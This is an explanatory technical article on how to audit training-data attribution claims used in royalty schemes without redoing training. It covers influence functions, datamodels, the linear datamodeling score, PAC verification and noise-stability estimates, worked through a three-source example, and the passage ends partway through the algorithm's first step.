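# How to check claims about training-data influence without redoing the training

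## What an influence claim says and why checking it usually means retraining

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained machine-learning model. Developers use it to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on and explain strange outputs, and a few companies now use it to decide which data suppliers to pay. An influence claim is a statement by one party to another that particular examples did or did not drive the model's behaviour. It is usually presented as a list of attribution scores, one for each training example or data source.

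In music, influence claims already help decide who gets paid. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that in September 2025 the Swedish Performing Rights Society (STIM) signed a licence on behalf of its 100,000 artists with Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users generate songs with AI. Under STIM's *License for AI services*, the AI company must use an approved attribution provider, which determines which recordings and works influenced a generated piece and to what extent. STIM divides the money for training equally among all licensed works, but ties the money for generated music to the works that influenced the output. It also calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and asks licensees for monthly analyses to evaluate the technology. Where attribution gives no reliable basis, STIM uses a different rule, based on how the works were used in training. The provider in the Songfox deal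 is Sureel. Its method is proprietary and has to run alongside the model's training, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Sweden's STIM built an ecosystem for training AI models on copyrighted music*.

Suppose a supplier in such a scheme gets a score of 0.1 but believes it deserves 0.3. The developer or a firm working for it computed the score, and the supplier has neither the model nor the computers to recompute it. The developer may also have a motive to misreport scores. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025) point out in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* that a developer who pays a fixed rate per unit of score can halve its bill by halving every score. If suppliers share a fixed pool instead, halving every score changes no payments, but the developer can still shift money to the suppliers it favours by raising their scores.

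### The counterfactual question

To settle the dispute, one has to know what the model would have done without the supplier's data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as an estimate of how a model's output would change if someone removed or reweighted a training example, and adds that the exact answer requires retraining.

We number the training examples from 1 to N and write a subset of them as a list x of N entries, where entry i is +1 if example i is in the subset and −1 if it is not. The output function f(x) is the measured behaviour of a model trained on the subset x. This behaviour can be anything measurable as a number, such as the error rate on a group of users or the model's confidence in a particular answer. Finding a single value of f requires training a model from scratch and measuring it.

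There are 2^N subsets, so nobody tabulates f. Retraining methods sample it instead, typically by letting each example enter a random subset independently with the same inclusion probability p. The attribution scores a₁, …, a_N then serve as the coefficients of a linear predictor,

a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N x_N,

also called a linear datamodel, which predicts f(x) from the list of inclusions alone and ignores what the examples contain. Since an entry moves from −1 to +1 when its example comes in, adding example i changes the prediction by twice its score.

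f is not quite a function, because starting weights and the order of the data vary at random, so two runs on identical data generally end in different models. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat a training run as one draw from a distribution and show that the average can miss much of a removal's effect. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average output most, but removing a neighbouring point changed the distribution most, because it made the retrained models far less certain while moving the average only modestly. Karchmer and colleagues fix the random seed, which makes f deterministic, but the scores then describe training under that seed, including its chance effects. Readers of an influence claim therefore need to know whether it concerns one seed or an average over many.

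### Leave-one-out, influence functions, empirical influence and datamodels

The leave-one-out effect is the most literal reading of the question. It is the value of f with every example included minus its value with one example missing. Measuring it for n examples takes n extra training runs, and more to account for randomness. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) calculates that estimating one effect with a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so 50,000 examples at σ = 0.1 would take about five million. Leave-one-out effects can also miss the joint influence of several examples. If a training set holds two copies of the same song, removing either copy alone may change nothing, and both then score zero.

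Influence functions approximate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The idea, which Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out step by step, is to give one training example z an infinitesimal amount of extra weight and to work out with calculus how the trained parameters θ would shift, and how that shift would change the loss L (the model's error) on a test example. The result is

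−∇L(test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise the loss fastest, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the average training loss curves around θ. Removing z amounts to giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so one multiplies by that. The Hessian has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. For a billion parameters that is 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert, and practical versions replace H with something cheaper.

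The derivation assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, with the curvature positive in every direction. Neural networks usually violate both conditions. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are meaningful anyway. They took a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and split the training text into the part that contained it and the rest. They trained one GPT-2-type language model on all the text and another on only the rest, and checked that only the full model had learned the property. They then looked at whether influence functions pointed to the part of the text that had taught it. On average the examples with high scores were relevant, but they did not always contain the property, and how often they did varied with the setting and the method. That is respectable for a research tool but weak support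 for an invoice, and a sceptical supplier could fairly ask for the score to be tested against real retraining.

Feldman and Zhang's method, empirical influence, retrains many models on random subsets of the data. For each example, they take the average outcome of the models trained with it and subtract the average outcome of the models trained without it. The same models serve every example, so the number of runs needed to estimate each influence with precision σ falls from about n/σ² to about 1/σ², where n is the number of examples. They used subsets of 70 per cent of the data and trained 4,000 models each for the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 models, their error bound is about 0.035 for each estimate, on a scale where 1 means that a single example turns a certain failure into a certain success. As a shortcut, they also tried retraining only the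 network's last layer on features learned from the full data, but this failed completely to detect memorised examples and gave much worse influence estimates.

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) starts from the same kind of pool and fits the linear predictor directly by ordinary regression. Each data point pairs a subset with the output of the model trained on it, and a penalty pushes most scores to zero. The main test case was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. The behaviour measured was the margin, the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The predictions correlated above 0.99 with the average outputs of models trained on fresh subsets, and they also held up when the removals were not random. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images, 0.4 per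 cent of the set, made retrained models get the answer wrong.

Empirical influence and datamodels are closely related. When examples enter the training set independently, the score that predicts f with the least squared error is exactly half the example's empirical influence.

However, the methods do not all estimate the same quantity, so some of their disagreements are not errors. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model simple enough (logistic regression on pictures of clothing) to compute the counterfactuals accurately. Even so, the ranking of examples by importance depended on whether they removed an example or gave it extra weight, and on whether they measured the model's raw score for an answer or its loss. A claim that "source 2 mattered more than source 3" is therefore incomplete until the claimant specifies which behaviour is measured,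 how the data is changed and how the counterfactual model is produced. In the notation above, the claimant has to state p and f, including the training recipe and the treatment of seeds.

Some payment schemes use a different kind of score, based on similarity. Bria's *Licensed training catalog*, the sales page of an image-generation company, promises suppliers that "Compensation ties to influence, not catalog size". Bria's *Attribution Technology* describes the engine that sets the compensation as searching for similarity patterns between a generated image and the training set. Two parties can agree to pay on similarity, and an auditor with access to the engine could check the score by recomputing it, without retraining. But similarity does not establish that the model needed the training image. Li and colleagues show that a similarity score equals an exact influence under one special counterfactual,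 a single small update to a readout over frozen features, which is very different from training without the image.

### What the retraining costs

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained about 3.15 million small networks: 1.5 million on a tenth of the data, 750,000 on a fifth, 300,000 on half and 600,000 on three quarters. With heavily optimised code, training a network on half of the data took 17 seconds on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, so the 300,000 runs of that size would take about 59 days on a single processor. Two years later, in *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) used datamodels for unlearning, which makes a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. They trained 20,000 models on random halves of the training set and found that 1,000 were enough for their less demanding purpose. Even so, they describe the regression approach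 as needing a prohibitive amount of computation outside small settings, and training a large language model 1,000 times to settle a royalty dispute would be impractical.

Datamodels need many more training runs than the few thousand Feldman and Zhang used to estimate every influence at once, because a datamodel sums its scores and their small errors add up. A predictor for CIFAR-10 sums 50,000 scores, and if each is off by an independent 0.01, the sum is off by about 0.01 × √50,000, or 2.2. An error that large makes the prediction useless for a quantity such as accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1. The penalty in the regression of Ilyas and colleagues helps by setting most scores to zero. Karchmer and colleagues note that the computation needed to find the best scores necessarily grows with N. If checking the scores took as much computation as finding them, only someone with resources comparable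 to the developer's could audit them.

At this point the phrase "the auditor cannot retrain" needs care, because people use it for two quite different situations.

Some auditors can do some training runs, but far fewer than they would need to compute the scores. For example, a university group with a single A100 could train 300 of the CIFAR-10 networks in an hour and a half, but would need two months to train 300,000. Other auditors cannot do even one run. This is usually the case for anyone checking a claim about a frontier language model, and for a supplier with no access to the training data.

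In the interactive protocol of Karchmer and colleagues, the claimant trains most of the models and the auditor re-runs a random few, so the protocol only works for an auditor who can afford some runs. The number of runs the auditor must do does not grow with N, but the expense of each run depends on the model. A few hundred runs take an afternoon for a small image classifier and are unaffordable for a large language model. An auditor who cannot train any models has to rely on weaker evidence, such as what can be learned from the final model alone.

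### An example with three data sources

The arithmetic of checking is easier to follow on a case small enough to write out in full. Let a developer buy data from three sources, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ record which of them enter the training set. Scoring whole sources in place of single examples changes nothing in the mathematics, and it suits a payment dispute better. *GUDA* (2026), a study of image generators, poses the same question for groups: how would the model behave had a whole group been absent from training? Each source enters a random subset with probability p = 1/2, so all eight subsets are equally likely. The behaviour is a margin, positive when the model gets a certain test question right, and it follows the formula

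f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.2x₁x₂.

The constant 0.1 is the average margin over the eight subsets. The term 0.5x₁ adds 0.5 when source 1 is in and subtracts 0.5 when it is out, so including source 1 raises the margin by 1.0 on average. By the same reasoning, sources 2 and 3 make average differences of 0.6 and 0.2.

The last term, 0.2x₁x₂, is an interaction. It adds 0.2 when sources 1 and 2 are both in or both out, and subtracts 0.2 when only one of them is in, so each source adds more to the margin when the other is included. Adding source 1 raises the margin by 1.4 when source 2 is present, but by only 0.6 when it is absent. Such an interaction could arise if one supplier provided a set of questions and another provided the answers.

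| Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | in | in | 1.2 |
| in | in | out | 1.0 |
| in | out | in | 0.2 |
| in | out | out | 0.0 |
| out | in | in | −0.2 |
| out | in | out | −0.4 |
| out | out | in | −0.4 |
| out | out | out | −0.6 |

An auditor who could train eight models could fill in this whole table and wouldn't need anyone's claim. But with 50,000 examples, the table would have 2^50,000 rows.

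The scores that predict f best at p = 1/2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with a constant of 0.1. They omit the interaction, because a sum of separate scores cannot represent a joint effect of two sources. If the three suppliers share 900 kronor in proportion to these scores, they receive 500, 300 and 100.

Leave-one-out effects give a different split. Removing source 1 from the full data lowers the margin by 1.4, removing source 2 lowers it by 1.0, and removing source 3 lowers it by 0.2. These effects add up to 2.6, but the three sources together raise the margin by only 1.8, from −0.6 to 1.2, because the joint effect of sources 1 and 2 is counted in full for each of them. Dividing the 900 kronor in proportion to these effects gives about 485, 346 and 69.

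The choice of p moves the scores in the same direction. For a general p, the best scores for the first two sources are 0.5 + 0.2(2p − 1) and 0.3 + 0.2(2p − 1), while source 3 stays at 0.1. At p = 0.7 the first two scores are 0.58 and 0.38, and as p approaches 1 they approach 0.7 and 0.5, half of the leave-one-out effects. The supplier of source 3 gets 100 kronor under one honest calculation and 69 under another, so they have good reason to insist that the contract fix p before anyone trains a model.

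## Testing scores on a few retrained models, and why a low error is not enough

An auditor who can do some training runs can test a set of scores directly. The claimant first commits to the scores and the constant. The auditor then draws random subsets of the training data with the agreed inclusion probability p, trains a model on each subset x with the agreed recipe, and measures the behaviour f(x). The average squared difference between f(x) and the linear predictor's value for x estimates the prediction error.

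The order of these steps matters because a claimant who knew the test subsets in advance could choose scores to fit them. With 50,000 scores to adjust and a few hundred known results, the claimant could almost always match every result exactly, but the scores would be useless for any other subset.

### How many runs the check takes

Suppose the behaviour is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, so that f(x) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the auditor moves any prediction outside that range to the nearer end of it. Each squared difference then lies between 0 and 1 as well. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the average of m independent numbers of this kind can stray from its expected value. The chance that it is off by more than ε is at most

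2 exp(−2mε²).

To keep this chance below δ, the auditor needs

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

training runs. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is 738 runs. With the small CIFAR-10 networks of Ilyas and colleagues, trained on half of the data, the whole check would take about three and a half hours on one A100. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs.

The formula does not include the number of training examples, N. Each run yields one squared difference, however large the dataset, and the inequality uses only the range of that value. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

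The number of runs needed also depends strongly on the range of the behaviour, which the expression 1/ε² leaves out. If f(x) and the prediction can each range from −1 to 1, the squared difference can be as large as 4, and the number of runs rises sixteenfold, to about 11,800. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer runs are enough when the squared differences vary little.

Testing many behaviours at once requires relatively few extra runs, because the auditor can put any number of test questions to the same models. To keep the chance of even one bad estimate below δ, the auditor divides δ among the questions. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so a thousand questions require about 2,120 runs, compared with 738 for one.

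### What an error of 0.22 means

Once the auditor has a good estimate of the prediction error, they have to decide whether to accept the claim. Karchmer and colleagues show why it isn't enough to check that the error is below some threshold. Suppose the auditor measures an error of 0.22 for the claimed scores. That measurement doesn't show whether 0.22 is the lowest error any scores could achieve, or whether other scores would reach 0.022, a tenth of the error.

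The three-source example shows how a developer who halves every score to save money can exploit this. The best scores, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, omit the interaction, so their predictions are 0.2 too high or too low on every subset, and their error is 0.2², or 0.04. No other scores give a lower error, so 0.04 is the residual.

| Sources included | f(x) | Prediction from the best scores | Prediction from the halved scores |
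|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| 1, 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| 1, 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2, 3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.25 |
| none | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.35 |

The halved scores are too low by 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. At p = 1/2 the squares of these shortfalls add to the residual, so the error is 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.1275. An auditor who does not know that the residual is 0.04 cannot tell from this error that the scores are wrong. Comparing the error with the variance of f(x), which is 0.39, doesn't help, because the halved scores still account for 67 per cent of the variance, which looks good.

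There is also a perfectly possible training process for which the halved scores would be the honest answer:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.25x₁ + 0.15x₂ + 0.05x₃ + 0.357x₁x₂.

In this case, the sources have half as much effect on their own, and the interaction between them is stronger. The best scores are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, and their error is again 0.1275. Any threshold that accepts this honest claim would therefore also accept the fraudulent claim in the other case.

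If the developer halves every score, an auditor can catch it with the same training runs by fitting a straight line through the measured values plotted against the predicted ones. The slope is 1 for the best scores and 2 for the halved ones. Favouritism is harder to catch because, as Karchmer and colleagues point out, small changes to a few scores barely change the error. Suppose the developer sets the score of source 3 to zero. The slope stays at exactly 1 and the error rises only from 0.04 to 0.05, while the supplier of source 3 loses its 100 kronor. An auditor who suspected this change could test for it, but with 50,000 examples there are far too many possible distortions to test for each with a few hundred runs.

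### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers who compare attribution methods usually report a rank correlation, the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it for one test question, they draw random subsets of equal size, each usually containing half of the training data. They train one or more models on each subset and average their outputs on the question. They also add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. Then they rank the subsets twice, by average output and by summed score, and compute the correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and a value near 0 means the scores do not help predict the ranking by output. The reported LDS is usually an average over many test questions.

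*LoRIF* (2026), which presents a way to run attribution on larger models, uses 100 subsets of half the data. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) built much larger collections of retrained models. For CIFAR-10 they used 300 subsets with 40 random seeds each, or 12,000 training runs. For the language models BERT and GPT-2 small, they used 400 subsets with 20 seeds each and only fine-tuned the models. On the GPT-2 collection, an influence-function method averaged over ten models had an LDS of 0.464, measured with five seeds per subset. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists the LDS among the most widely used metrics in recent work, but says it takes too much computation to use for routinely tuning a method's settings.

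Because the LDS compares ranks, halving every score leaves it unchanged. In the three-source example, the rank correlation over all eight subsets is 0.99 for both the best scores and the halved ones. The subsets usually all have the same size, and in that case adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the LDS either. But it can change what suppliers are paid, even when they share a fixed pool. If the developer adds 0.3 to each of the three scores, they become 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the split of the 900 kronor changes from 500, 300 and 100 to 400, 300 and 200.

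The LDS's insensitivity to scale does little harm when researchers use it to compare attribution methods. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, for example, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) divided the fine-tuned parameters of an image generator into 128 groups and used the LDS to find out which groups gave the most useful attribution signal. They only had to compare methods on the same retrained models, so the scores could be in any units. Scores used to calculate an invoice, however, must be on a fixed scale.

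A low LDS is also hard to interpret, partly because of randomness in training. Vary and colleagues show that if an auditor averages R runs per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of the variance due to random seeds to the variance due to the choice of subset. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, which they convert to rank correlation.) They estimate λ at 3.43 for the median CIFAR-10 question, so with the customary five seeds, even flawless scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.77. For BERT fine-tuning, where λ was 0.19, flawless scores would reach 0.98.

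Their remedy is to train at least two models per subset, estimate the seed variance from the differences between them, and subtract it. Two seeds per subset were enough to reproduce the usual five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. They also correct a bias that comes from using few subsets. With this correction, 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 were as accurate as 96 without it. Benchmarks therefore need less computation, but the savings partly depend on averaging over hundreds or thousands of test questions, and a dispute about one song may involve only one test question.

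Seed noise also affects the squared error if the claim concerns an average over seeds and the auditor trains only one model per subset. The measured error then includes the seed variance, which at λ = 3.43 would be much larger than the rest of the error. The auditor can avoid this by training two models on each subset with independent seeds and multiplying their prediction errors instead of squaring one, because independent noise cancels out of the product on average.

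The other difficulty is that quite different functions of the training subset can have the same scores, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) shows. In its example, a model succeeds only if its training data include source 1 or 2 and also source 3 or 4. Each source's score is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the sources could arrive. By symmetry each source gets 1/4, the same score it would get if success simply rose by 1/4 with each additional source. The summed score is therefore 1/2 for every pair of sources, although four of the six pairs succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined on subsets of half the data, because the predictions are all equal and have no ranking.

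The same thing happens with the scores of a linear datamodel. At p = 1/2, the best score for each of the four sources is 3/16, with a constant of 9/16, and the residual is about 0.105. A purely additive f with the same constant and scores has a residual of zero. An auditor who tests this correct list of scores will therefore measure a residual of about 0.105 for the first function and zero for the additive one.

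Heidari and colleagues also measured how much predictive power can be lost by giving each group of training data a single score. They trained small transformers on a reasoning task in which some of the eight groups duplicated one another and others were useful only in combination. A nonlinear predictor fitted to 128 of the 256 possible subsets had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results on unseen subsets. When they replaced that predictor with the sum of one Shapley value per group, the correlation fell to 0.39. The task was designed to contain strong interactions, so the loss may be smaller on ordinary data. But the result shows that careful, honest scoring can still produce a poor LDS, because adding up individual scores can't capture interactions between groups.

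### Measuring the gap

Karchmer and colleagues propose to judge a claim by how much worse it is than the best possible claim of the same form. This gap is the prediction error of the claimed scores minus the residual, and the auditor accepts the claim if the gap is at most a tolerance ε. Here are the numbers for the three claims considered so far.

| Claimed scores | Prediction error | Gap | Rank correlation over the eight subsets |
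|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.1275 | 0.0875 | 0.99 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

An auditor with a tolerance of 0.05 would reject the halved scores but accept the claim that gives source 3 nothing. The tolerance therefore has to depend on how much an error would matter. It can't be arbitrarily small, because an honest claimant only has estimates of the best scores. Karchmer and colleagues warn that if the claimant's estimation error exceeds ε, the auditor may reject an honest claim. This could easily happen to a claimant who uses influence functions instead of retraining.

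With the gap, the auditor also doesn't have to guess a sensible threshold for the error, but does need to know the residual. The direct way to learn the residual is to find the best scores, which is the work the auditor was trying to avoid.

### PAC verification

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for machine learning in general. They call their framework PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical model of learning from examples. A powerful but untrusted Prover exchanges messages with a weaker Verifier, who then accepts or rejects an answer. Karchmer and colleagues adapt the framework to attribution, where the claimant is the Prover, the auditor is the Verifier and the answer is a list of scores. A protocol must meet three conditions.

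- Completeness: if the Prover follows the protocol, then with probability at least 1 − δ the Verifier accepts scores whose gap is at most ε.
- Soundness: whatever the Prover does, and however much computing power it has, the probability that the Verifier accepts scores with a gap above ε is at most δ.
- Efficiency: the Verifier's work is at most some fixed power of (1/ε) · log(1/δ), and so does not grow with N.

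Soundness allows the Verifier to accept a Prover who breaks the rules, as long as the scores are within the tolerance.

Suppose that in the simple check, the Verifier accepts only if the prediction error is at most ε. The error is the gap plus the residual, and the residual is never negative, so any scores that pass have a gap of at most ε, and the check is sound apart from sampling error. But an honest Prover fails whenever the residual alone is larger than ε. In the three-source example, a Verifier with a threshold of 0.03 would reject the best possible scores. With a threshold of 0.13, it would accept them, but it would also accept the halved scores. Without knowing the residual, the Verifier has to give up either completeness or soundness.

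If the residual is zero, the error equals the gap, so the Verifier needs only the simple check. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point about learning. In their setting, the Prover offers a rule that sorts examples into two classes, and the loss of a rule is the share of examples it gets wrong. The Verifier wants to know whether the rule is within ε of the best one in some agreed family. If the best rule makes no mistakes, on the order of 1/ε² random examples are enough to check this. Finding a good rule takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the family is. Since d can be arbitrarily large, learning can require more examples than checking by any factor. But if nobody knows the best loss, a rule with a loss of 15 per cent might be excellent for its family or very poor, and the Verifier cannot tell which just by testing the rule.

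### When checking is cheaper than learning

The Prover can sometimes supply convincing evidence about the best loss, as Goldwasser and colleagues show for rules based on cut-offs. In one family, each rule answers "no" below some point on a line and "yes" above it. Suppose the Prover points to a lower region whose "yes" cases make up 10 per cent of all examples, and a higher region whose "no" cases make up another 10 per cent. A rule that gets any of these "yes" cases right must have its cut-off below the higher region, so it gets all of these "no" cases wrong. Every rule in the family therefore has a loss of at least 10 per cent, and the Verifier needs only a few random examples to confirm the two percentages. For a richer family with d cut-offs, the Prover sends d such pairs of regions. The Verifier can check all the pairs using roughly √d examples in total, whereas learning takes on the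 order of d. The guarantee is somewhat weaker here, since the accepted rule may have twice the best loss, plus ε.

Their protocol is for Fourier-sparse functions, which can be written as a sum of a few products of the inputs. The function f in the three-source example is one, with five terms. Learning these functions from random examples alone is infeasible under a widely held assumption in cryptography, but a Prover who can evaluate the function at any point makes it feasible. The Verifier sends the Prover a list of points to evaluate, and arranges the list so that it already knows the answers at a random few of them. A Prover who gives many false answers will probably get one of those wrong. The number of examples the Verifier needs grows with the number of inputs. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, later removed that dependence, leaving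 only the number of terms and the desired precision. An auditor checking attribution needs this kind of improvement, because the inputs there are the training examples.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a family of rules for which verifying, even with the Prover's help, takes about as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Each rule answers "no" on exactly half of the possible inputs. If the right answer is always "yes", the best rule is the one whose "no" half contains the fewest examples. To confirm that a rule is close to the best, the Verifier has to learn a lot about where the examples lie.

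Even for the favourable families, the Verifier needs a minimum number of random examples. Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, proved that this minimum is at least on the order of √d/ε² for every family of VC dimension d. If learning takes on the order of 10,000 examples at a given precision, verifying takes at least on the order of 100. In the hard case behind the proof, the labels are either coin flips or very slightly biased, and the Verifier has to tell which, whatever message the Prover sends. For one family, rules that answer "yes" on a union of d intervals, they also give a protocol that needs only about √d examples for a fixed precision. The Prover describes how the examples are distributed, and the Verifier tests that description. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) has since shown that PAC verification in general is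 closely related to this kind of testing.

Mutreja and Shafer also propose a more modest standard, in which the Verifier compares the answer with what a named algorithm would achieve on average, rather than with the best possible answer. This might suit attribution contracts that prescribe a scoring method, because a claimant could meet the standard even if the method is some way from optimal.

An attribution auditor can estimate the residual of a linear predictor with N scores using a number of training runs that does not depend on N. This is possible because the auditor knows exactly how the random subsets are drawn, since the parties have agreed on p, and can also choose which subsets to train on, including pairs with a chosen amount of overlap. The family of linear predictors gets richer as N grows, so the √d bound would make the number of runs grow with √N if it applied here, but it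 covers Verifiers who see only random examples and must be prepared for any distribution of them.

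## Estimating the best possible error without finding the best scores

An auditor who knew the residual could subtract it from the measured prediction error to get the gap. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to estimate the residual without finding any scores. The auditor trains pairs of models on overlapping subsets of the data and measures how quickly their outputs become less similar as the overlap shrinks. To see why this works, we first split f into parts using harmonic (or Fourier) analysis, which for subsets needs only multiplication and averages.

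### Splitting f into separate effects and interactions

The formula for the three-source example is already split in the right way:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.2x₁x₂.

The formula has a constant, a term for each source and one for the interaction between sources 1 and 2. Every function of the training subset has exactly one formula of this kind, with a coefficient for each possible group of examples. Many coefficients may be zero, as they are here for {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. With N examples there are 2^N groups, so the full formula can be as long as the table of all values of f. Heidari and colleagues point out that it can be much shorter if only small groups interact.

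The coefficient of a group is the average, over all subsets, of f(x) multiplied by the entries of the group's members. For source 1 alone, this is half the difference between the average margin with the source (0.6) and without it (−0.4), or 0.5. For sources 1 and 2 together, it is half the difference between the average margin when both or neither are included (0.3) and when only one is (−0.1), or 0.2.

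A positive interaction like this one means that the two sources complement each other. Duplicates have a negative one. Suppose a model can reproduce a song if its training data contain at least one of two copies, and let f be 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. Then

f(x) = 0.75 + 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.25x₁x₂.

*ProxySPEX* (2025) searched for interactions among the CIFAR-10 training images and found very similar images that were redundant and images from different classes that reinforced each other.

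At p = 1/2, the products for two different groups are uncorrelated. If one multiplies x₁ by x₁x₂, for example, the result is +1 on half of the subsets and −1 on the other half. When one squares f and averages, all the cross terms therefore vanish and only the squared coefficients remain. In the three-source example they are

0.01 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.40,

which is indeed the average of f(x)² over the eight subsets. The squared coefficient of a group is its weight, and B_k stands for the total weight of all groups with k members. Here B₀ = 0.01, B₁ = 0.35 and B₂ = 0.04.

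### Formulas for the residual and the gap

A linear predictor has a constant and a term for each example, but no interactions. Let c₀, c₁, …, c_N be the constant and the single-example coefficients of f. Subtracting the predictor from f changes these coefficients to c₀ − a₀, c₁ − a₁ and so on, and leaves the interactions as they were. At p = 1/2 the prediction error is therefore

(c₀ − a₀)² + (c₁ − a₁)² + … + (c_N − a_N)² + B₂ + B₃ + … + B_N.

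The claimant's choices affect only the squared differences, which are all zero if each score equals the corresponding coefficient of f, so the single-example coefficients are the best possible scores. The residual is the total weight of the interactions, B₂ + B₃ + … + B_N. The gap is the sum of the squared differences between the claimed scores and the best ones, including the squared difference for the constant. For the halved scores, the gap is 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.0875.

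For other values of p, the entries no longer average zero, and products of different groups are correlated. The remedy is to subtract the average 2p − 1 from each entry and divide by the standard deviation, the square root of 4p(1 − p). The same argument then works with the rescaled entries. If the claimant uses the best constant for the claimed scores, the gap is

4p(1 − p) × [(a₁ − a₁\*)² + … + (a_N − a_N\*)²],

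where the starred values are the best scores for that p. The factor is 1 at p = 1/2 but only 0.36 at p = 0.9, because examples that are almost always included have little effect on the average error. Setting the score of source 3 to zero costs the developer 0.01 in prediction error at p = 1/2 and 0.0036 at p = 0.9. Parties who want scores close to leave-one-out effects, and therefore choose a high p, also make wrong scores harder to detect. (Some authors code inclusion as 1 and 0. Their scores are twice as large, and the factor is p(1 − p).)

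These formulas require the predictor to include a constant. Karchmer and colleagues write their predictor without one, as a sum of scores times inclusions, although they use the same formula for the residual. At p = 1/2, the lowest error without a constant is the residual plus B₀, the square of the average output. In the three-source example, this raises the error only from 0.04 to 0.05. But for an accuracy that averages 0.8, it would add 0.64, and the auditor would reject honest claims at any sensible tolerance. The omission is probably shorthand, since their appendix includes the constant when describing the residual. Ilyas and colleagues also fit a constant but leave it out of their notation. In a real audit, the claimant has to send the constant with the scores.

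### Noise stability

There are too many groups for the auditor to add up the interaction weights one by one, but the auditor can get their total from noise stability.

Draw a random subset x and make a second subset x′ from it. For each example, keep its status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise draw the status afresh, with the usual inclusion probability p. The second subset is then an ordinary random subset too, but the two are correlated. At ρ = 1 they are identical, and at ρ = 0 they are independent. Now train a model on each subset and multiply the two outputs. The noise stability h(ρ) is the average of this product over many such pairs:

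h(ρ) = average of f(x) f(x′).

Consider what a single example contributes at p = 1/2. If its status was kept, the product of its two entries is 1. If its status was drawn afresh, the product averages zero. Overall it therefore averages ρ. An interaction between two examples survives only if both keep their status, so its contribution shrinks by a factor of ρ², and for a group of k examples the factor is ρᵏ. Terms from different groups again cancel out. This gives

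h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + … + B_N ρᴺ.

Noise stability is a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are the weights. This also holds for other values of p, with the rescaled entries.

At ρ = 1 the polynomial is the sum of all the weights, so the residual is h(1) − B₀ − B₁. On a graph of h, B₀ is the height of the curve at ρ = 0 and B₁ is its slope there. If f has no interactions, the graph is a straight line. Otherwise it curves upwards, and the residual is the vertical distance at ρ = 1 between the curve and its tangent at ρ = 0.

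### The algorithm

To estimate the slope at zero, the auditor needs h at a few small values of ρ. Karchmer and colleagues use a version with three steps.

1. Estimate h at 0, ρ, 2ρ and 1, for some small ρ. At 0, ρ and 2ρ, each product takes a pair of training runs. At 1 the two subsets are identical, so the auditor can train one model and square its output.
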